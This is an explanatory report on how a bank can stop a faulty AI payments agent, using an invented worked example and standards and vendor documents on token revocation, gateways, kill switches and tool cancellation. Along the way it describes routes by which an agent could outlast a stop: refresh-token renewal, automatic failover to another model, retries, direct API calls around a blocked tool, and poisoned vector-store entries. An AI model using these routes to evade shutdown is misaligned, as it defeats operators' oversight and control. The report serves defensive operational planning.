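# How a financial firm stops an AI system by revoking credentials, suspending API access and freezing task queues

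## The parts of an AI system in a bank and the points where it can be stopped

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through other software. Banks, brokers and insurers use agents for work that clerks used to do, such as reading payslips, answering queries about late transfers and correcting faulty payment instructions. An agent has several parts, and some can keep working after others have stopped. When an agent goes wrong, the firm's operators (the staff who run its systems) can therefore choose to revoke its credentials, suspend its API access, disable the model endpoint, block its tools, freeze its task queues or lock its vector stores.

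Banks already use some of these systems daily. By October 2025, the New York bank BNY had more than 100 "digital employees" with logins and human managers, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025). Microsoft's *The making of a frontier firm*, a supplier's account of its own customer, puts the number at nearly 140. Westpac, an Australian bank, runs five agents in its lending processes on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, according to iTnews' *Westpac plugs five AWS AI agents into core lending processes*. Part of that system therefore belongs to a cloud provider. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, expects AI systems to start transactions and execute decisions within limits agreed beforehand.

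A joint paper by British regulators, summarised in Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, defines an agent as a program that, besides looking things up, breaks a goal into smaller tasks, executes actions such as payments and keeps a memory of past interactions. Each of those abilities depends on a separate piece of software.

### The model and the software around it

The model only produces text. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between AI agents on blockchains, treats it as a component that generates candidate actions, while the surrounding software executes them and feeds the results back. The main part of that software is the orchestrator, which runs the agent's steps. It sends a description of the task to the model endpoint, the network address where the model receives requests and returns answers. The model replies with the name of a tool and the inputs for it. A tool is a function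 or service that the agent can call, such as "read customer file". The orchestrator calls the tool, adds the result to the description and sends both back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer.

The model therefore never accesses a bank account directly. An operator who cuts off the model stops it from choosing another action, but a tool call that the orchestrator has already made continues to run.

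*Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) distinguishes designs with a fixed number of model calls per task from those in which the model determines the number. Operators can work out how many steps a half-finished task has left only if the number is fixed.

A single tool call can also trigger several actions. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026), a catalogue of ways to connect models to other software, describes composite tools. The model issues one call, and the server behind the tool creates a ticket, notifies the person responsible and posts a message to a channel. The server must also handle partial failures. If a stop arrives between two of those steps, the half-finished job is on the server, where the model can't reach it.

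The orchestrator needs a credential to call a tool. A credential is anything a program presents to prove its identity or rights. It is usually a short-lived access token, which lets its holder call a service until the token expires or the service refuses it. The orchestrator can use a longer-lived refresh token to get new access tokens. Calls commonly pass through a gateway, a checkpoint that can refuse them, before they reach the firm's APIs (application programming interfaces), the sets of requests that its systems accept from other programs.

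Where these parts run affects what a shutdown stops. *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes two layouts. In the older one, the agent, the code it executes and its credentials share one container (an isolated package of running software), and the run ends when the container stops. In Anthropic's hosted product, the orchestrator runs outside the container where code executes, so shutting down that container does not shut down the orchestrator. The software also keeps a log, which it only ever adds to, of every model call, tool call and result, so an investigator can reconstruct the whole run afterwards.

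The system also has two kinds of storage. A task queue is a stored list of jobs, and the program that takes jobs off the list and runs them is called its consumer. A vector store is a database that finds text by similarity of meaning, which the agent uses for reference or as memory. Both keep their contents when the model and the orchestrator are off.

### One payment, from arrival to commit point

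The example that follows and all its figures are invented, but the work it describes is real. About 5% of cross-border payments run into problems that lead to manual intervention, at a cost to the industry of more than $2 billion a year, according to BNY's *Payment investigations*. Infosys BPM's *Going straight for smooth cross border payments* explains that a payment goes into a repair queue when key data is missing or the payment system cannot recognise it. Bank software like that described in Oracle's *Message Repair* also has a queue where staff correct and resubmit messages that the payment network has refused.

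BNY uses an agent for part of this work. The agent reads the address on a cross-border payment, calls a mapping service to find out which country an ambiguous place name such as "York" is in, checks the country code and submits the corrected payment to a human reviewer. Microsoft reports that validations that used to take five or six minutes now take under 30 seconds.

The invented agent works for a British bank and has more freedom because it approves its own corrections. It approves 20 payments a minute, averaging £4,000 each, or £80,000 a minute. Its intake queue holds 1,500 rejected payments, 75 minutes of work at that rate. Its access token lasts 60 minutes. Approved payments go to a release queue, which holds 90, worth £360,000. A consumer takes payments off the release queue and sends them without calling the model. Five more, worth £20,000, are in flight, meaning the consumer has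 begun to process them but they have not yet taken final effect.

The agent shares some of these parts with other teams in the bank. The consumer logs in through a service account (an account that belongs to a program rather than a person), and the human payments desk uses the same account. The fraud team uses the same vector store as the agent. The payments desk is also the fallback, which does the agent's work while the agent is off. It can repair 3 payments a minute, so the 1,500 in the intake queue would take it more than eight hours, even if no new ones arrived.

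Suppose a customer paying a supplier £4,000 gets one digit wrong in the sort code, the six-digit number that identifies a British bank or branch. The bank's payment software rejects the instruction and writes a task to the intake queue. When the task reaches the front, the orchestrator sends its details to the model. The model outputs a request for similar cases, and the orchestrator retrieves some from the vector store. The model then selects "read customer file", the orchestrator presents its access token at the gateway, and the gateway allows the call. The file shows earlier payments to the same supplier with the right sort code. Two more tool calls correct the payment and approve it, and the approval call places it on the release queue. The model is no longer involved after this. The consumer takes the payment from the queue and uses the service account to send it to Faster Payments,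 the British system for near-instant transfers.

That last step contains the commit point, after which the program that started an action can no longer withdraw it. The *Faster Payments System Principles* (2026), a guide by the system's operator, Pay.UK, states that a payment "cannot be revoked or recalled" once the bank has sent it to the central infrastructure. Before then, the bank can cancel a standing order or a future-dated payment, because it keeps these itself until they are due, and it can hold a suspicious payment for investigation. Afterwards, it can only try to get the money back, which does not cancel the original payment. A bank that has sent many payments in error may send the receiving banks a recovery file, and *How Faster Payments work*, Pay.UK's public explanation, mentions industry procedures for the help that banks must offer after a mistake.

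Other systems have different commit points. In CHAPS, the British system for high-value payments, a payment becomes irrevocable when it settles across accounts at the central bank, according to the Bank of England's *CHAPS Reference Manual* (2025). Faster Payments normally settles between banks only three times on a banking day, so a payment can become irrevocable hours before the banks settle. For a broker's AI agent, the final system is a trading venue, where the broker can usually withdraw an order until the venue matches it with another.

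### Why switching off the building may not be enough

The bluntest way to stop the payments agent would be to cut power to the data centre that houses it. *Why an AI 'Kill Switch' Is Harder Than It Sounds*, a May 2026 article in the financial-technology trade publication A-Team Insight, explains why this might fail. The article responds to a proposal by British MPs for emergency powers to order such shutdowns. It accepts that a shutdown could halt a training run or suspend a model's service where the whole system sits in one place. But capital-markets software is designed to survive the loss of a site. Traffic may move to another region, back-up environments may start, containers may restart elsewhere and queued tasks may keep running. An agent may also have launched jobs in other systems before the power was cut.

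If the hypothetical bank had a second site with a copy of the release queue and its own consumer, that site could send the 90 approved payments while the first site was offline, even if the model was off at both sites.

A-Team Insight objects that shutting down a faulty agent could do disproportionate harm, because trading systems, settlement, risk calculations and compliance archives may depend on the same infrastructure and be interrupted too. A narrower stop does less harm, but it requires the firm to know where the agent runs, which identities it uses and what it can affect. Without that knowledge, the firm must either leave a dangerous system on or disable unrelated services. The article supports this with reasoning about how such systems are built, but offers no test or incident, and whether the effects it describes would occur depends on the design of the particular system. *Authorization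 Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) takes a similar view of the underlying problem, counting credentials, queues and operations at outside providers among the things through which an agent outlives the process that started it.

### Six actions and where they cut

A-Team Insight proposes controls at several layers instead of a single switch, and lists six actions that operators should be able to take. The diagram shows where each action acts on the payments agent.

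```
Rejected payment
      |
      v
INTAKE QUEUE: 1,500 tasks <------------ freeze task queues
      |
      v
ORCHESTRATOR <--> MODEL ENDPOINT <----- disable model endpoint
      |      <--> VECTOR STORE <------- lock vector store
      |           (shared with fraud team)
      |
      |  access token: 60 minutes <---- revoke credentials
      v
GATEWAY <------------------------------ suspend API access
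      |
      v
TOOLS: read, correct, approve <-------- block tools
      |
      v
RELEASE QUEUE: 90 payments <----------- freeze task queues
      |
      v
CONSUMER: 5 payments in flight <------- revoke credentials
      |   (service account shared with human desk)
      |
======|======== COMMIT POINT ==========================
      v
FASTER PAYMENTS CENTRAL INFRASTRUCTURE
```

- Revoking credentials withdraws the keys, tokens or certificates that a program presents. In the example there are two to consider, the agent's access token and the service account through which the consumer sends payments.
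- Suspending API access makes the gateway refuse the agent's calls, whatever credential comes with them. The cut falls between the orchestrator and the bank's other systems.
- Disabling the model endpoint removes the address at which the model answers. The orchestrator can still run, but it receives no new choices of action.
- Blocking tools takes away particular functions and leaves the rest. The bank could block "approve payment" and let the agent go on reading files and drafting corrections.
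- Freezing task queues stops consumers from taking further jobs while the jobs stay on the list. The example has two queues to freeze: the intake queue feeds the agent, and the release queue feeds the payment system.
- Locking the vector store closes the agent's reference library to reading, writing or both. Operators would do this if they suspected that false or harmful text in it was steering the agent.

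The article's sentence naming these actions doesn't give their order or how quickly each one takes effect. An operator whose agent is approving £80,000 a minute needs to know both, and has five questions to ask about each action.

An action may stop new choices by the model, new tool calls, the sending of work already in a queue, or payments in flight. If only the model endpoint were turned off, the consumer would still send the 90 payments on the release queue.

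The time a stop takes to work runs from the order to stop the agent to the last payment that gets through, which can be much later than when a control panel shows the agent as off. Each minute the agent keeps approving adds 20 payments to the release queue.

Stopping the AI system at some points would also disrupt other work. Revoking the service account would stop the consumer, and with it the human desk that is supposed to take over. Locking everyone out of the vector store would deprive the fraud team of a reference source, possibly while a fraud is under way.

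Operators may need to undo a stop, since a false alarm is always possible. A-Team Insight lists controlled restoration of service among the things a firm must plan for. Restoring a task queue is easier if it was frozen with its tasks intact than if someone emptied it and it has to be rebuilt.

How an operator stops an AI agent affects what evidence survives. Investigators will want to know which payments the agent changed, what information it relied on and which credential it used. Those records are in the logs, queues and vector store, so an operator who stops a queue by deleting it may also delete the only list of the payments waiting in it.

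## What revoking credentials and disabling endpoints does, according to standards and product documents

When an operator revokes a credential, the system that issued it marks it invalid, but the payments agent stops only when a service that receives its calls acts on the change. Some services check with the issuer on every call, some check now and then, and some never check. How many payments get through depends largely on which kind of service the bank has.

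Many firms issue access and refresh tokens under OAuth 2.0, a standard way to give programs limited access to APIs.

### Tokens that a service verifies alone and tokens it looks up

An access token can be self-contained, meaning that it carries its own expiry time, permissions and the issuer's digital signature. ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), by security researchers, describes how services check such tokens from Entra, Microsoft's identity system. The service verifies the signature with the issuer's public key and reads the lifetime and permissions from the token, without contacting the issuer again. If the bank's gateway works like this, it will keep accepting the agent's token until the token expires, even if the operators have already revoked it at the issuer. The same delay affects people's accounts. Azure DevOps, a Microsoft service for software teams, can take up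 to an hour to react when a firm deletes a user's account, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* page for that service.

The alternative is a token that is only a reference to a record at the issuer. The gateway can't read anything from it, so it has to query the issuer. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardizes this query, which also works for self-contained tokens. The gateway sends the token to the issuer, which must check whether the token has expired or been revoked before replying that it is active or inactive. Once the operators revoke the agent's token, the gateway refuses the agent's next call.

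That holds only if the gateway queries the issuer on every call. Richer allows services to cache the issuer's responses, which reduces network traffic but leaves a period in which a revoked token still works. He suggests turning caching off in highly sensitive systems, despite the extra load.

Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu's *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (2013) is the standard for revoking tokens. A program sends the issuer a token along with its own login details, and the issuer checks that the token belongs to that program before invalidating it. The procedure suits a user who logs out or uninstalls an app, because the request comes from the program that holds the token. At the bank, that program is the agent's orchestrator. Operators who don't trust the orchestrator need to use the issuer's own administrative controls, which the standard permits but does not specify. Parecki's draft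 *Global Token Revocation* (2026) proposes a standard request that a security tool could send to an issuer to revoke all of a user's tokens.

The issuer returns the same success code whether it has revoked a token or received an invalid one, so an operator in a hurry who pastes in the wrong string could believe that the intended token has been revoked. If the issuer replies that it is temporarily unavailable, the sender must assume that the token still exists and try again later.

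Refresh tokens are easier to revoke than access tokens. The orchestrator presents its refresh token only to the issuer, so the issuer can refuse it at the next renewal without notifying anyone else, though Lodderstedt and colleagues note that an issuer with several servers may need time to update them all. The standard requires issuers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens.

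If the operator revokes the refresh token and the issuer can't revoke access tokens, the agent can keep using its current access token until it expires. If the operator revokes only the access token, the issuer may leave the refresh token valid, and the orchestrator can use it to get a new access token within seconds. The operator therefore needs to revoke both tokens and know how the gateway checks the access token.

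### How many payments a valid token lets through

Suppose the bank's gateway verifies tokens by itself, and the operators block renewal the moment they decide to stop the agent. The agent can continue until its current access token expires. If tokens last T minutes and the timing of the decision is unrelated to when the issuer created the token, the token's age is equally likely to be anything from 0 to T, so it has an average of T/2 minutes left. In the worst case, the issuer has only just created the token and all T minutes remain.

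```
average further approvals    = r × T/2 = 20 × 30 =   600
worst-case further approvals = r × T   = 20 × 60 = 1,200
```

At £4,000 each, these approvals are worth £2.4 million on average and £4.8 million at worst. The agent's intake queue holds 75 minutes of work, so it would not run out first. The 90 payments on the release queue and the five in flight are additional to these totals, because the consumer sends them through a different account.

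The average depends on an assumption about the token's age that may be wrong. Some software renews tokens before they expire. If the orchestrator renews its token ten minutes early, the remaining life is always between 10 and 60 minutes, and the average rises to 35 minutes, or 700 approvals. If the agent tends to go wrong soon after starting a new session, its token will usually be young and the number of approvals will be closer to 1,200.

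### Shorter tokens, more lookups or pushed notices

The simplest remedy is to shorten the token's lifetime. If it were 5 minutes, the agent would make 50 further approvals on average, worth £200,000, and 100 at worst, worth £400,000. Lodderstedt and colleagues mention short-lived tokens as an alternative for issuers that cannot revoke access tokens immediately.

Shorter tokens increase traffic to the issuer and make agents more dependent on it. An agent that runs all day would renew a 5-minute token 288 times, compared with 24 times for a 60-minute token. That is little extra work for one agent but adds up for a bank with hundreds of programs. Dependence is the bigger problem. If the issuer is down for five minutes, an agent with a 60-minute token has about a one in twelve chance of needing a renewal, while an agent with a 5-minute token is certain to need one and stops until the issuer recovers.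 Microsoft tried shorter tokens and found that they made its services less reliable for users without removing the risk, according to its *Continuous access evaluation* page for Entra, which gives no figures.

Looking up every token on each call reduces the delay further but makes the bank depend on the issuer for every call. With three tool calls for each payment, the example agent would cause 60 lookups a minute. If the gateway reused each answer for a minute, it would need only one lookup a minute, but the agent would make 10 more approvals after revocation on average, and 20 at worst. The bank must also decide in advance what the gateway does when the issuer doesn't answer. The gateway can refuse every call, which also stops agents that are working properly, or accept tokens unchecked, which lets revoked tokens keep working during the outage.

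A third approach is for the issuer to notify the services that accept its tokens as soon as something changes. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation (2025), which sets identity standards, approved three specifications for such notices. One of them, *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), defines "session revoked" and "credential change" messages and covers software identities as well as people. A message can include the time of the revocation, and a bank could measure its delay by comparing that time with the time of the first refused request.

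The specification standardises the notice, but developers still have to build each service to act on it. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum features for compatible products, and a product can comply without supporting every use case in the profile.

In Microsoft's version of pushed notices, Exchange, Teams and SharePoint subscribe to events such as the deletion of an account, and refuse that account's tokens once the notice arrives. Microsoft aims for a near-immediate response but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. Because the services no longer rely on expiry to end access, Microsoft lets tokens in these sessions last up to 28 hours. This makes applications more stable, but if a notice failed to arrive, a token could keep working for more than a day.

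Coverage is narrower for software than for people. An August 2026 post in the Technical Community, discussed in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026), presented "instant revocation" for service principals, which are identities that belong to applications. But according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, this applies only to requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, and excludes managed identities, which Azure, Microsoft's cloud, creates and manages for customers. Instant revocation would therefore not cover a payments agent that used Entra tokens to call the bank's own payment API.

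If a pushed notice takes d minutes to reach the gateway, the agent stops when the notice arrives or the token expires, whichever is earlier. The token expires first with probability d/T, and in those cases the agent continues for d/2 minutes on average. Otherwise it continues for the full d minutes. The overall average is therefore d − d²/2T, or about 13 minutes for a notice that takes 15 minutes and a 60-minute token.

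| How the gateway checks the agent's token | Further approvals, average | Further approvals, worst case | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| By itself, 60-minute token | 600 | 1,200 | £4.8 million |
| By itself, 60-minute token, notice arrives after 15 minutes | about 263 | 300 | £1.2 million |
| By itself, 5-minute token | 50 | 100 | £400,000 |
| Lookup at the issuer, answers reused for 1 minute | 10 | 20 | £80,000 |
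| Lookup at the issuer on every call | 0 | 0 | £0 |

The last row assumes that the issuer updates its record immediately, and it excludes calls the gateway has already let through. The figures are calculated from the behaviour the documents describe. A later section covers revocation delays that researchers measured in controlled tests.

### API keys, cloud sessions and certificates

Some credentials are API keys rather than OAuth tokens. An API key is a fixed string that a service usually compares with its own list on each call. It often has no expiry date, so it works until someone deletes it from that list. Deletion takes effect once every server that checks the key has the updated list. The bank must delete the key at the service that accepts it, because if it only removes the key from the agent's settings, any other copies will still work.

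Replacing a key may not stop the agent either. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company that sells software for connecting systems, offers a feature that stores keys in a central vault and gives programs only a reference to them. When the firm changes a key in the vault, every model proxy (a gateway for calls to AI models) that uses the reference picks up the new key on its next call. This helps against a thief who has the old key, if the firm also cancels that key at the model provider. It would not stop a faulty agent that calls the model through the same proxy, because the proxy would use the new key for the agent's calls.

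Westpac's lending agents run on Amazon's cloud, AWS. AWS gives programs temporary credentials through roles, which are named sets of permissions that a program takes on for a limited session. A session lasts one hour by default and up to 12 hours if the customer chooses, according to AWS. Nobody can cancel the credentials before they expire, but an operator can make them useless by changing the permissions behind them. AWS checks those permissions every time the credentials are used, according to its *Permissions for temporary security credentials*.

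AWS's "Revoke active sessions" button attaches a rule to the role, denying every action to any session that began before a cut-off time, according to *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, in the edition for the AWS European Sovereign Cloud. AWS sets the cut-off about 30 seconds after the click, to catch sessions that start while the rule is still spreading through its systems. Sessions that begin later are unaffected, so if the payments agent's orchestrator can still take on the role, it can open a new session half a minute after the click and continue working.

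The operators therefore also need to change the role's permissions. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* warns that such changes may take a few minutes to apply. An explicit denial is safer than merely removing permissions from the role, because a file store or other resource may have its own list of who can use it, and removal may leave that access open. The session button has no effect on requests made with a user's long-term keys.

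Much like a self-contained token, a certificate carries the issuer's signature and an expiry date, which the receiving system can check without contacting the issuer. To detect a revoked certificate, the receiver has to consult a published list of revoked certificates or query the issuer. If it does neither, the certificate keeps working until it expires, which can be months away. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale's "credential change" message can report a revoked certificate by its issuer and serial number, but only to systems that receive such messages. Receivers also tend to check a certificate when a connection opens, so operators should close the agent's existing connections.

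### Kill switches sold for AI agents

Some suppliers now sell these controls as kill switches for AI agents. Okta, an identity software company, explains on a support page that to use its kill switch, an administrator must manually disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the authorization server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but its existing tokens stay valid until they expire or the administrator revokes them.

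If the payments agent used Okta with self-contained 60-minute tokens, it would approve an average of 600 more payments after an administrator completed all three steps, on top of any it approved while the administrator was carrying them out. Disabling the authorization server would also stop any other program that used it from getting new tokens.

Okta's switch does not activate automatically when an agent misbehaves. Okta plans to add automatic triggers but has not released any. Customers who want a fast response have to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for the staff who respond to them.

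MuleSoft makes larger claims for its "Agent Kill Switch". When introducing it in a blog post, MuleSoft said that operators could halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole tenant (one customer's entire account), with either a soft stop, which lets current work finish, or a hard stop, which cuts traffic immediately. The company also said that the switch revokes the agent's tokens and holds even if the agent tries to evade it. When the product became generally available, MuleSoft added that a stopped agent would be blocked from every model proxy and that other agents would refuse its requests. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* repeated several of these claims in September 2026 but reported no tests of them.

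MuleSoft's instructions for customers, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, describe the switch more narrowly, as a rule that the customer adds to a model proxy. When an operator quarantines an agent, every proxy with the rule blocks that agent's identity. The customer has to add the rule to each proxy separately, so a quarantined agent could still reach a model through a proxy the customer overlooked. The feature works only on gateways that the customer runs itself. The instructions explain how to quarantine a single agent, but not how to stop one request, one session or a tenant, or how to choose between a soft and a hard stop.

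The rule also depends on correct identification, because it compares the identity in the agent's token character for character with the list of blocked agents. A second rule, which detects suspicious behaviour, must read the identity in the same way, or operators may block a name that the first rule never matches. MuleSoft quarantines an agent only after a person has reviewed the case. The operator can later restore access, and the software logs both the quarantine and the restoration.

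At the example bank, this quarantine would cut the agent off from the model but leave the release queue running. The blog posts also say that the agent's credentials are revoked. That would matter more to the bank, but the instructions do not cover it, so the bank should test it before relying on it.

### Suspending API access at the gateway

Suspending API access avoids the problem of tokens that stay valid after revocation, because the gateway can reject a valid token. According to PolicyLayer's *What is a Kill Switch for AI Agents?*, a supplier's page, such a stop should take effect in under a second.

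MintMCP, which sells a gateway between agents and their tools, has a single setting that stops all of an organisation's traffic. According to MintMCP's *Operational controls*, existing sessions fail on their next request. The setting blocks people as well as agents. This is a drastic way for a bank with dozens of agents to stop one of them, though it may be justified if nobody knows which one is at fault. A gateway that can refuse calls from one identity is less disruptive, but only if the faulty agent has its own identity.

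Suspending access at the gateway blocks only new calls that pass through it. A call the gateway has already forwarded continues in the payment system. If the bank's payment API accepts calls from elsewhere on the internal network, the orchestrator could use its valid token to call the API directly. In the example, the consumer on the release queue doesn't use the gateway, so it would keep sending the 90 approved payments.

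The orchestrator may also keep running after the gateway has cut it off. Unless programmed otherwise, it passes each refusal back to the model, which may then request the same tool again or a different one. These calls fail, but they clutter the logs and add to the charges for using the model.

### Disabling the model endpoint

If the bank hosts the model on its own servers, its operators can disable the endpoint by removing its network address or shutting down the servers. Removing the address blocks new requests but lets the model finish those it has already received. One of its responses might be a request to approve another payment, which the orchestrator would carry out if it was still connected. Shutting down the servers ends the unfinished requests too. Both methods affect every team that uses the endpoint, so they are poorly suited to stopping a single agent that uses a shared model.

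If the bank rents the model, it can cut off its own access but can't switch off the provider's servers, which also serve other customers. It can delete its key at the provider, block the provider's address on its network, or have a model proxy refuse the agent's requests. Deleting the key would stop every program in the bank that uses it, whereas the proxy can refuse only the payments agent, as MuleSoft's quarantine does.

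In either case, failover software may treat the disabled endpoint as an outage and switch the orchestrator to a model in another region or at another provider. MuleSoft advertises that users can move every agent from OpenAI to Anthropic by changing one reference. In an emergency, the operators would need to know where such settings are and turn off any that switch models automatically, either before they disable the endpoint or at the same time.

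Changing the model could make matters worse. If a false entry in the vector store caused the bad corrections, a different model might read the same entry and make the same mistake, and it may be untested on the bank's instructions.

Retries cause a related problem, because orchestrators commonly repeat a failed call on the assumption that the fault is temporary. The repeated calls achieve nothing while the endpoint is off, but the agent may resume by itself as soon as the endpoint is back on. At the example bank, it would have up to 1,500 payments in its intake queue and would start approving them at 20 a minute, perhaps before anyone had found the original fault. MuleSoft claims in a blog post that its quarantine makes automatic retries harmless. This is plausible if the proxy keeps a record of which agent it has blocked and so refuses each retry, but a bank that has simply turned off its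 endpoint has no such protection when it turns the endpoint back on.

Rejecting a token can also prompt a retry. When a Microsoft service rejects a token before it expires, it signals the client software to ignore its stored copy and get a new one from Entra. Compatible software does this automatically, using its refresh token. Entra will refuse the request if the operators have disabled the identity itself, but if they have blocked only the access token, the software may regain access almost immediately.

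### The costs of cutting off access

Revocation causes the most unintended disruption when programs and people share an account. At the example bank, the consumer and the payments desk share a service account. AWS similarly warns that its button for revoking sessions cuts off everyone using the role, and that they may lose unsaved work.

AWS lets an operator deny access more narrowly, to one named session or to all sessions with the same "source identity", a label that stays with a program when it switches roles. The label only works if someone set it when the session began. A firm that gave all its agents the same role and no labels can't separate them during an emergency. MuleSoft likewise requires customers to register each agent under its own name before they can quarantine it.

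Revocation can also remove the access needed to clean up. Suppose the agent has approved a £4,000 payment to the wrong account and the payment is still in the release queue. If the bank's software lets only the approver withdraw an approval, revoking the agent's token removes the simplest way to cancel the payment. The same can happen inside a composite tool, where a server has completed two of three steps and needs the agent's token to undo them. The bank could avoid this with a separate emergency credential that only lets staff cancel approvals, but it would have to create and test the credential beforehand. MuleSoft's promise that a restored agent returns to its exact earlier state would not help, because the half-finished work is in the bank's payment system.

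A quarantine or gateway block is quick to lift because the agent's credentials remain in place. Restoring access after deleting an API key takes longer, because staff have to create a new key and install it in every program that used the old one. On AWS, revoking sessions also forces legitimate users to start new ones, and the AWS command-line tool may keep using its stored copy of the revoked credentials until someone deletes it.

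Restoring an account can take longer than disabling it. Microsoft says that when a firm re-enables a user soon after disabling them, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise the account and Exchange takes 35 to 40. If the bank's payment systems took 40 minutes to recognise the agent again after a false alarm, the agent would miss 800 approvals. The payments desk could repair 120 payments in that time if the operators had not also revoked the desk's account.

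## What blocking tools, freezing queues and locking vector stores does, according to technical documents

Revoking a credential or disabling a model endpoint stops everything that depends on it. For a narrower stop, operators can block particular tools, hold the tasks in a queue or lock the vector store the agent reads from. The agent stays logged in and can sometimes keep doing part of its work.

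### Three places to block a tool

The operators could block the payments agent's "approve payment" tool in the agent's configuration, at the server that provides the tool, or in the payment system that receives the approval.

The firm blocks the tool in the configuration by removing it from the list that the orchestrator sends to the model. The model no longer receives a description of the tool and will usually stop requesting it. This is quick and affects no other agent, but the agent can easily get around it, even by accident. A task that began before the change may still have the tool's name in its text, so the model can request it again, and the orchestrator will make the call unless it checks each request against the new list. A second copy of the agent may still be running on the old configuration. An agent that can write and run code may be able to bypass the tool by using its access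 token to send the same request directly to the payment system.

A tool server, or a gateway in front of it, can refuse a tool call regardless of the agent's configuration. PolicyLayer sells a gateway in which one rule both removes a tool from the agent's list and refuses any attempt to call it. PolicyLayer's sample rule also refuses calls by default, which would cover a tool that a developer adds later and forgets to classify. Neither the server nor the gateway can stop a request that reaches the payment system by another route.

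The payment system can reject approvals from the agent's identity whatever route they take, including those made through composite tools. For example, a block on the name "approve payment" would not stop a tool called "resolve case" that corrected a payment, approved it and wrote to the customer, but the payment system would still reject the approval. This works only for a program with its own identity. The agent has one, but the consumer shares an account with the payments desk.

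### Leaving the agent able to read

If operators block only the tools that make changes, the agent can still recommend corrections for staff to make, much as BNY's agent does. At the example bank, operators would have to block "correct payment" as well as "approve payment". Otherwise the agent would keep changing sort codes in customers' payments, and staff would have to find the bad changes before approving anything.

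Kovrr, which sells software for managing AI risk, recommends sorting tools in advance by whether anyone can undo their effects. According to its *Agent Incident Response* (2026), a firm can usually reverse a change to a database row, can't reverse an email, and may be able to reverse a transfer of funds within a certain time. The claim about transfers is optimistic for Faster Payments, where the bank can only ask for the money back. Still, the sorting helps a bank decide which tools to block first and which should always need a person's confirmation.

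An agent that can only read can still leak customer data in its requests to a model or mapping service outside the bank, or give bad advice that a hurried reviewer accepts. If the operators suspect a leak, they need to block the reading tools too. The agent then can't do anything useful, but the orchestrator will keep taking tasks from the intake queue and failing at them unless someone freezes the queue.

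### Cancelling a call that has already started

Blocking a tool prevents further calls to it. To stop a call that is already running, the orchestrator has to ask the server to cancel it. Two open standards define such requests. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent give tasks to another. The current version of MCP dates from July 28, 2026, and developers download its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) by Anthropic, which created the protocol. Version 1.0 of A2A became final on March 12, 2026, according to Ghumare's developer guide, *A2A v1.0* (2026).

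To cancel an ordinary MCP request over the web, the orchestrator closes the connection on which it is waiting for a response. The Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) requires the server to treat any disconnection as a cancellation. If the orchestrator runs the tool server as a local program, it instead sends a notice with the request's identifier. The server should then stop work, but it may ignore the cancellation if it has already finished or if the request "cannot be cancelled". The standard doesn't define which requests those are, so the tool's developer decides.

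After a cancellation, the server should not send a response, and the orchestrator should ignore one that arrives late. Operators may therefore not know whether the call took effect. Suppose the orchestrator calls "approve payment" for a £4,000 payment and closes the connection half a second later. Its log will show a call with no result, and staff will have to look in the release queue to find out whether the server had already put the payment there.

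Stopping a tool also depends on the tool's own code. The Model Context Protocol's library for the Ruby programming language gives a running tool a signal to check, but does not force it to end. If the developer didn't write that check, the tool runs to completion and the library discards its response, so an approval could succeed without the orchestrator receiving any sign of it.

Longer jobs need a different kind of cancellation. Under *Tasks*, an extension to the Model Context Protocol, a server can reply to a tool call with a task number and do the work in the background. The server alone decides whether to do this, so operators can't tell from a tool's name which kind of cancellation will work. To cancel a background task, the orchestrator has to send a separate cancel request. The server must acknowledge the request, but the acknowledgement doesn't prove that the work has stopped. The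 server doesn't have to stop it, and the task may still finish normally.

The extension also lets the orchestrator delete its records of a task as soon as it sends the cancel request. A bank should keep these records, because staff need the task number to check what happened. A gateway that blocks all of the agent's traffic will also block the cancel request, so operators need their own way to send one. Older tool servers may follow different rules, because the Model Context Protocol (2026) redesigned this feature after firms had used an experimental version in production.

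### Cancelling work at another firm's agent

A2A matters when the bank's agent has passed work to an agent outside the bank. If the payments agent had asked a supplier's agent to investigate a missing payment, blocking tools at the bank's gateway would not affect the tools that the supplier's agent uses. Ghumare points out that A2A is designed to hide the other agent's tools, memory and plans from the calling agent, which receives only a task number and the task's current state.

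Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the caller can request cancellation, but success is "not guaranteed" because the task may have finished already or the other agent may not support cancellation at that stage. Disconnecting doesn't stop an A2A task, which continues independently of any connection used to follow it. Shutting down the bank's orchestrator would therefore cancel ordinary MCP calls over the web but leave A2A tasks running.

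| Work under way | How the orchestrator cancels it | What the receiving side must do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MCP call over the web | Closes the connection | Treat this as a cancellation, though it may ignore one it can't carry out |
| MCP background task | Sends a cancel request | Acknowledge the request, but not necessarily stop |
| A2A task at another agent | Sends a cancel request | Attempt to cancel, with no guarantee of success |

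The operators may not have the task number. The other agent assigns it, and by default an A2A call doesn't return until the task has finished or needs more input. To cancel before then, the operators have to request a list of the bank's tasks, which comes in pages of up to 100, find the right ones and cancel them one at a time. If someone has already revoked the credential that the bank used with the supplier, the operators can't list or cancel the tasks.

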